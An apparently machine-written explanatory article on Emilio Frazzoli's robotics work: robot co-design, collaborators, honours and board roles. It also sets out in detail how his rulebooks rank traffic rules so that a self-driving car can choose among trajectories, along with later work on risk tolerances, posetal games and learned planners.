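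A hypothetical delivery robot has two possible designs, both good enough to avoid obstacles. The first uses a $100 camera and a $900 computer, which together draw 60 watts. The second uses a $1,500 lidar and a $200 computer, which together draw 25 watts. Batteries cost $1 per watt-hour.

| Design | Parts | Total cost, 8-hour shift | Total cost, 24-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and large computer | $1,000 | $1,480 | $2,440 |
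| Lidar and small computer | $1,700 | $1,900 | $2,300 |

The best sensor depends on the robot's task, but someone who picked the cheapest sensor first would take the camera in both cases. For the eight-hour shift, the camera makes the robot cheaper but the lidar design uses less energy, so a co-design tool would keep both and let the buyer choose. For the 24-hour shift, the lidar design is cheaper and also uses less energy, so the tool would discard the camera design.

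The arithmetic is easy with two designs, but ten options for each of six components give a million combinations, not counting the choice of where to mount the sensors on the robot. The answer is also only as accurate as the figures for each component, and a sensor's error rate in rain is harder to look up than its price.

Dejan Milojevic developed this approach for mobile robots in his ETH doctorate, which he defended in May 2024. *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* accepted the main paper from this work, *CODEI*, in March 2025. *CODEI* selects perception and decision-making together for a given task, and applies this to self-driving cars. Gioele Zardini, Frazzoli, Censi and others had already used co-design on a larger scale in 2023, to assess future transport services.

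### Collaborators and former students

Censi has been Frazzoli's most consistent collaborator at ETH, working with him on the karma papers, co-design and interactions between drivers. Saverio Bolognani and Florian Dörfler, of ETH's Automatic Control Laboratory, contributed to the karma papers. Ezzat Elokda, the papers' lead author, has since moved to the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm.

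Zardini moved from ETH to MIT, the reverse of Frazzoli's move. He is now an assistant professor there and a principal investigator at LIDS, Frazzoli's old laboratory. MIT's *Gioele Zardini* gives both 2023 and 2024 as the year of his ETH doctorate. He also spent time at nuTonomy in Singapore and created Autonomy Talks, a series with more than 180 recorded lectures.

Alessandro Zanardi finished his doctorate under Frazzoli in November 2023 with a thesis on "urban driving games", which treat traffic as a game between drivers. He now works as an engineer at the Zurich company Embotech, according to the Zardini Lab's *Alessandro Zanardi*. Milojevic stayed in Frazzoli's group as a postdoctoral researcher, and in 2025 he was teaching a control course with over 300 students.

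Abolfazl Lavaei wrote at least eight papers with Frazzoli in 2022 and 2023, mostly on mathematical guarantees for control systems. One estimates a self-driving car's collision risk from data, which is relevant to the problem of proving safety that Frazzoli had raised in his MIT lecture.

Two of his closest collaborators are in the United States. Sertac Karaman, who worked with him on RRT*, leads a group at MIT, where Zanardi was a visitor in 2023. Marco Pavone worked with him on robotaxi fleets and co-design and is now faculty co-director of Stanford's Sustainable Mobility Center, according to *Rethinking transport* in Highways News.

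### Honours

The IEEE Control Systems Society lists all the honours below except the first, which comes from Moblab. IEEE is the international association of electrical and electronics engineers.

| Year | Honour | What it recognises |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | CAREER award, US National Science Foundation | Promising researchers early in a faculty career |
| 2015 | George S. Axelby Award, IEEE | An outstanding paper in the IEEE's main journal on automatic control |
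| 2017 | Kiyo Tomiyasu Award, IEEE | Early and mid-career work on technologies with promising uses |
| 2019 | IEEE Fellow | Distinguished achievement by a member |
| 2022 | George N. Saridis Award, IEEE | Leadership in robotics and automation |
| 2022 | Test of Time award, Robotics: Science and Systems conference, with Karaman | The RRT* papers |

The society's biography links the IEEE honours to his work in robotics, autonomous systems and intelligent mobility in general. It quotes no citations and does not name the paper that won the Axelby award. It ties only the Test of Time award to particular work. That award came three years after Solovey and colleagues pointed out the gap in the RRT* proof. The gap evidently carried little weight, given how many people were using the algorithm.

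### Outside roles and present position

Since leaving Motional, Frazzoli has invested in Embotech, which makes software that drives trucks and cars around factory sites, logistics yards and mines. Two ETH researchers founded the company in 2013. In December 2021 it raised 10 million Swiss francs from investors led by the car-parts maker ZF Friedrichshafen, with Frazzoli as one of the private backers, according to Embotech (2021). Its chief executive, Andreas Kyrtatos, told Greater Zurich Area, which promotes the region to businesses, that Frazzoli had joined the board. The Org also lists him as a board member.

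Embotech's business fits the advice he gave in his MIT lecture, because its customers own enclosed land where vehicles can run without a driver from the start.

He is also one of the eight directors on the board of the Swiss Association for Autonomous Mobility (SAAM). In his statement on joining, he said that Switzerland has no technology giants or carmakers that can afford the huge investments self-driving needs, and suggested it try to lead in policy, regulation and technical niches instead. Its many small cities, linked by efficient public transport, resemble much of Europe more than American suburbs or Asian megacities do. Foreign companies could therefore enter the European market through Switzerland, testing services that take people to and from the station or serve rural areas.

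He very probably still holds his ETH chair in December 2026. The ETH Board's *19 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (May 2026) lists ten professors who are leaving ETH, some as late as January 2027, and he is not one of them. Frazzoli was born in 1970, so he is also younger than the eight who are retiring, who were born between 1956 and 1962.

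## How does he think a self-driving car should choose between conflicting rules?

Frazzoli proposes ranking the rules by importance and having the car generate many possible trajectories, then pick the one that breaks the rules least. He gave most of his reasons in the MIT lecture. In 2019 he and his nuTonomy colleagues published a formal version, called a rulebook.

### Against scripts and against pure learning

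At the time of the DARPA Urban Challenge, teams controlled their cars with long lists of if-then statements and hand-written state machines. Frazzoli said such logic is very hard to write and essentially impossible to debug. He spent months at a naval air base in Weymouth, Massachusetts, driving a rental car in the robot's way while the team adjusted its settings, and he vowed never to do it again. In the race, Caltech's car entered a junction and reversed out of it, which ended its run, because of a bug that a capable team had failed to find in months of work on the software.

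One of nuTonomy's own drives shows how quickly a script becomes unmanageable. The light turns green and the car waits for a pedestrian. Then it comes to a truck parked in its lane, with a motorcycle approaching from the other direction. It creeps past the motorcycle and is beside the truck when the truck sets off, so it has to wait again before it can return to its lane.

Some developers respond by having the car learn how to behave from a great deal of driving data. Frazzoli feared that it would learn the wrong thing. The first version of nuTonomy's traffic-light code made the car speed up at a yellow light, because that was how the programmer's brother drove. A person wrote that code, so the story illustrates the danger but isn't evidence that learning algorithms do the same. He also thought learned behaviour was hard to correct. Engineers can see which artificial neurons were active when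 a car made a mistake, but he compared this to scanning someone's brain during a film, which doesn't explain how the brain works. He wanted engineers to be able to find the cause of a mistake and fix it.

He said the rules of the road are few enough to write down, since any American 16-year-old can learn them from a booklet. By his count they fall into about a dozen subjects, such as speed, parking and who yields to whom. But the rules, the road and the other road users can combine in too many ways for anyone to code the right response to each, and he argued that nobody can collect training data for every combination either.

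### Checking instead of generating

Frazzoli's solution relies on the fact that judging a trajectory is much easier than inventing a good one. The work of checking one candidate grows only in proportion to the number of rules. With 15 rules and 10,000 candidates, a computer makes 150,000 checks, however many situations are possible in principle. He mistakenly called this quick checking a feature of "NP-hard" problems, though the error doesn't affect his argument. Problems whose proposed answers can be checked quickly make up the class NP, while a problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in that class.

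Planners such as RRT* generate candidate trajectories by growing a large graph of possible motions. Engineers write each rule in a formal language, and software translates it into a small state machine that tracks how closely a trajectory follows the rule. The planner combines these machines with the graph, so that each point records the car's position, the time, and which rules the car has broken to get there. Choosing a trajectory then becomes a familiar shortest-path problem in which rule violations count as distance.

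The planner has to allow violations because sometimes no trajectory satisfies every rule, and the computer still has to control the moving car. Frazzoli had worked on this problem before nuTonomy began its road tests. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013), which he co-wrote, presents a method for finding a trajectory that satisfies the most important parts of a specification when satisfying all of it is impossible. Another paper he co-wrote, *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013), built the idea into RRT*. Among the least unsafe trajectories that reach the goal, its algorithm picks the one that minimizes a cost function. The team also ran the algorithm on a self-driving vehicle.

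In the lecture, the ranking was a complete lexicographic order, so the slightest violation of a higher-ranked rule is worse than a large violation of a lower-ranked one. Frazzoli cited Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, under which a robot must obey orders unless doing so would harm a human, and claimed that people organise all their sets of rules this way.

### Rulebooks

Frazzoli and six co-authors made the idea precise in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019). They define a rule as a function r that takes an outcome x, meaning the movements of the car and everyone around it, and returns a number. Zero means full compliance, and a higher number means a worse violation.

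Each rule needs a measure of how badly the car breaks it, because a simple pass or fail would be little use once the car has to break a rule. For a speed limit, the measure might be the number of seconds spent above the limit. For a rule against hurting people, it might be the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid the crash still brakes as hard as it can.

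A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with a pre-order of priority. One rule may rank above another, two may rank equally, or their order may be left open. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y).

For x to be at least as good as y, x must do better on a more important rule wherever it does worse. If x is at least as good as y but not the reverse, x is strictly better. Censi and colleagues proved that these comparisons never form a cycle.

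Suppose a truck blocks the lane and a motorcycle is approaching. The rules, from most to least important, are to avoid collisions, reach the destination and stay in the lane. The collision score measures the force of any impact, the destination score is 1 if the car never arrives, and the lane score counts seconds outside the lane.

| Trajectory | Collision | Destination | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|
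| Wait behind the truck forever | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pass after the motorcycle has gone | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Pass at once and scrape the motorcycle | 0.2 | 0 | 3 |

Passing at once is the worst option under the first rule. Waiting forever and passing later tie on that rule, but only passing later gets the car to its destination, so the car passes later. A weighted sum could lead to a different choice. If one point of collision counted as much as four seconds outside the lane, passing at once would score 0.8 + 3 = 3.8, lower than the 4 for passing later, and the car would scrape the motorcycle to save a second.

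The order of the lower rules also matters. If keeping the lane ranks above reaching the destination, waiting forever is the best option and the car stays stuck. If neither rule ranks above the other, waiting forever and passing later are incomparable, because waiting is worse for reaching the destination, passing later is worse for keeping the lane, and no higher rule separates them. Both are still better than passing immediately.

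A rulebook that ranks every rule, without ties, gives the lexicographic ranking from the lecture, so the rulebook is more general. It was meant to let a specification leave open whatever its writers don't care about. But the planner still needed a complete order, so nuTonomy's developers had to fill the gaps before a car could drive. The main change from the lecture was that the specification's writers could leave some of the ranking to the developers.

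A developer can fill the gaps in a rulebook by ranking two unranked rules, merging two equally ranked rules into one score, or adding a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues proved that none of these changes reverses a strict preference in the original rulebook. An international rulebook could therefore hold the rules that apply everywhere, and each country could refine it without reversing its strict preferences.

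They also tested how blame changes a car's choice. They had the planner of a nuTonomy Renault Zoe respond to two virtual vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both coming slowly towards it. At 9.5 metres per second and with braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the Zoe needed about 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted alike, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed, which shows that putting liability first can make a crash worse.

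### Trolley problems and the jaywalker

In a trolley problem, someone has to choose who dies in an accident that nobody can prevent. Frazzoli called most of these puzzles "totally stupid", since no car will ever have to choose between killing Mother Teresa and killing Hitler. But he and his co-authors wrote in a 2019 paper that trolley problems are not idle speculation for a self-driving car. The two views are consistent if he objects only to unrealistic puzzles, and he praised a trolley problem that Censi had devised.

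Frazzoli considered a case in which a pedestrian jaywalks in front of a self-driving car. If the car stays on course, it will certainly kill the pedestrian, who is at fault. If it swerves, it will kill an innocent bystander with probability P. He thought the car should clearly swerve if P is 0 and stay on course if P is 1. The answer must change at some value of P in between, but nobody knows which.

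A real car's cameras can be wrong, so there is a second probability, Q, that the jaywalker is there. If the car swerves to avoid a jaywalker who isn't there and kills someone, the company will find that hard to explain. Whether the car should swerve then depends on both probabilities, and someone has to draw a boundary between the combinations where it swerves and those where it doesn't.

The boundary varies widely even between simple policies. A car that minimised expected deaths would swerve whenever P was less than Q, so at Q = 0.8 it would accept almost an 80 percent chance of killing the bystander. If an innocent life counted four times as much as the jaywalker's, the limit would fall to 20 percent. If a rulebook put harm to innocent people strictly first and scored it by its probability, the limit would be zero, and the car would kill the jaywalker to avoid a one-in-a-million risk to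 the bystander.

### Who should write the rules

Frazzoli said the biggest challenge in self-driving is that society has never stated precisely how it wants cars to behave, whether or not a human is driving. He looked everywhere for a mathematical definition of right of way and found none. Nobody had specified how near or how fast an approaching car must be before another driver has to wait.

His favourite example was a Swiss rule that drivers must not obstruct or endanger road users who behave according to the rules. Read literally, it would allow self-driving cars to hit anyone who jumps a red light. The rule also requires special care when others are visibly breaking the rules, but doesn't specify what a driver should do. Frazzoli also wanted legal judgments to be based on what happened on the road, not on what the car perceived. Otherwise a company could avoid blame by removing sensors.

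nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules for its limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups, down to rare cases such as not scaring farm animals. Human safety comes first, comfort and progress come near the bottom, and the authors considered every priority in between open to discussion. They wanted national or global regulation, after public debate, to settle at least the rules on safety and liability. Frazzoli told Schlaefli that coding these is "not something we should simply leave in the hands of engineers" at private companies. In the lecture he said that he shouldn't decide such questions himself either.

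The missing numbers are easy enough to write down. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules with exact thresholds, including a clearance of about 1.9 metres when passing a cyclist, plus an allowance that grows with speed. Getting a public authority to adopt such numbers is harder, and so is interpreting the law. In *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) consider a child who steps out just beside a marked crossing, believing that the car must stop. Developers have to make assumptions about such cases, but a rulebook doesn't record why its writers ranked one rule above another. Salem and colleagues want developers to document each assumption and its legal source, scenario by scenario.

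Frazzoli does not appear to have spoken publicly about risks from AI beyond vehicles.

### Tiny risks under a top rule

No action in traffic is perfectly safe. If the top rule scores the chance of hitting someone, even a tiny difference in that chance overrides every rule below it, as in the jaywalker case. The 2019 definition avoids this in theory because it scores outcomes after they happen, but a car has to choose before it knows the outcome.

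Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, a co-author of the 2019 paper who is now at Iowa State University, has proposed a remedy. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a measure of risk ρ, such as the expected score or the worst case, and a tolerance γ. The score of a trajectory τ becomes

max{ρ(τ) − γ, 0},

so any risk within the tolerance counts as zero and the lower rules can decide.

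The paper's example uses invented probabilities and has a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The collision score is the square of the speed at impact. Avoiding pedestrians ranks first and keeping the lane second. Traffic flow and comfort rank below both, with neither placed above the other.

| Trajectory | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Expected collision score | Other violations |
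|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 0.225 | None |
| Brake gently | 1% | 1.75 | Slight delay |
| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | 0 | Delay and discomfort |
| Keep going, 1 metre to the side | 0.1% | 0 | Lane position |

Gentle braking is the most dangerous choice on average because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. If the car tolerates no deviation from any rule, it brakes hard to a stop for people who would almost certainly have stayed on the pavement. If it accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision, it keeps going. If it accepts no collision risk but tolerates a metre's deviation from its lane, it moves over.

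The tolerance answers the objection, but it is the kind of number that Frazzoli said nobody knew. The car also stops distinguishing between risks below the limit, so it would accept a 0.09 percent chance of hitting someone, rather than no chance, to spare its passengers a slight jolt. Designers could reduce this problem by adding another collision rule lower in the order.

The usual way to plan under a strict order of rules is to optimise the top rule first, then the second without giving up anything on the first, and so on. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Frazzoli's group that he co-wrote, shows that this can trap the car in a position that looks fine for the top rules but is bad for all the others. Its method instead starts with a weighted sum of all the rules and gradually reduces the weights of the lower-ranked rules towards zero. Every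 rule can then influence the search early on, and the strict order still applies in the limit.

They tested both methods on recorded traffic from Waymo. The two tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios. They then built 15 versions of a scene in which another vehicle cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam. The usual method stayed behind that vehicle every time, while the new one changed lanes in 14 versions and ranked better in 13. In one of the two exceptions, its car had exceeded the speed limit by 1.15 metres per second for a fifth of a second. Under the strict order, that made staying in the jam rank better, even though the researchers ignored differences below 0.001 on each rule.

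### When other drivers respond

The surrounding cars in those tests replayed their recorded movements and could not react. In the lecture, Frazzoli had played down the need for interaction. He suspected that people invented the rules of the road to avoid negotiation. If drivers all keep right, they don't have to dodge each other like people in a corridor. But even identical robots can get in each other's way. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, describes a ride in a Waymo that couldn't change lanes because the Waymo beside it didn't make room.

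*Posetal Games*, which Frazzoli wrote with Zanardi, Censi and others, combines ranked rules with game theory. Each driver judges outcomes by several measures arranged in a partially ordered set, or "poset", so some measures may not be ranked against each other. The paper gives two conditions on the drivers' preferences that guarantee at least one Nash equilibrium in which no driver chooses at random, if each driver has a finite number of options.

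Suppose two robots meet head-on in a narrow corridor. Avoiding a collision comes first, while keeping a good distance and staying inside a marked area are not ranked against each other. A robot can squeeze past inside the area or leave it to keep its distance. Both options are better than crashing, but neither is better than the other. A robot gains nothing by switching between them, so the game may have several equilibria, and the robots still need a way to settle on the same one.

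*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) applies these games to ships. Maritime rules apply to each pair of vessels, so a ship may have to hold its course for a vessel overtaking it and turn away for another crossing its path. The rules put avoiding a collision first but don't rank the lesser duties, so Frazzoli's claim that all human rules form a hierarchy is too strong.

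Their method derives each ship's preferences from a general legal guideline, and owners can add private goals that rank below it. Lercher and colleagues proved that these additions can remove equilibria but never create new ones, so the result stays legal. In seven encounters with two to four vessels, they showed that every broken rule was either impossible to satisfy or in conflict with a rule that ranked higher or was not ranked against it. Combining a legal guideline with private goals is close to the arrangement proposed in 2019, in which regulators would set the main priorities and manufacturers would fill in the rest. A busy junction would be a much harder test because it has many more road users, most of them human.

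### Learned driving

Learned systems have advanced a great deal since Frazzoli's lecture. Waymo was completing more than 250,000 paid rides a week when its interview appeared in McKinsey's *‘The inflection point has arrived’*, although that figure doesn't measure how much of the driving is learned. Motional's own move towards learned behaviour is a bigger problem for his argument.

A learning system that generalises well can handle combinations of rules and road users that were not in its training data, so Frazzoli was too pessimistic when he argued that it would need examples of every combination. But companies must still collect a lot of data in each new city, where the streets, signs and driving customs differ, as the researcher Alexandre Alahi explains in EPFL's *When self-driving cars become socially intelligent*.

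Frazzoli accepted some use of learning. He suggested, for example, studying when drivers honk to find out how close counts as cutting someone off. The 2019 paper lets developers use data to learn lower-priority rules and settings, such as the clearance from an obstacle, while safety rules keep the highest priority. The paper claims that a car could then adapt without compromising safety, even if someone tampered with the data. That can hold only for the rules themselves, because a rule against hitting pedestrians won't help if the car's perception system misses one.

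More recent work uses rules to train or evaluate driving systems. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) uses rules about road boundaries, red lights and right of way to train a system that predicts trajectories. *ScenicRules* (2026) is a driving benchmark with ranked groups of rules whose priorities can change with the situation. For an ambulance on duty, for example, progress may rank above the rule against driving into oncoming traffic.

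Wongpiromsarn's method can also rank trajectories generated by a learned planner. This fits Frazzoli's original argument, which requires many candidates but doesn't depend on where they come from. A neural network could generate trajectories and a rulebook could be used to choose among them, so engineers could see which rule decided the choice. But if the network generates no safe trajectory, the rulebook can only identify the least bad one.
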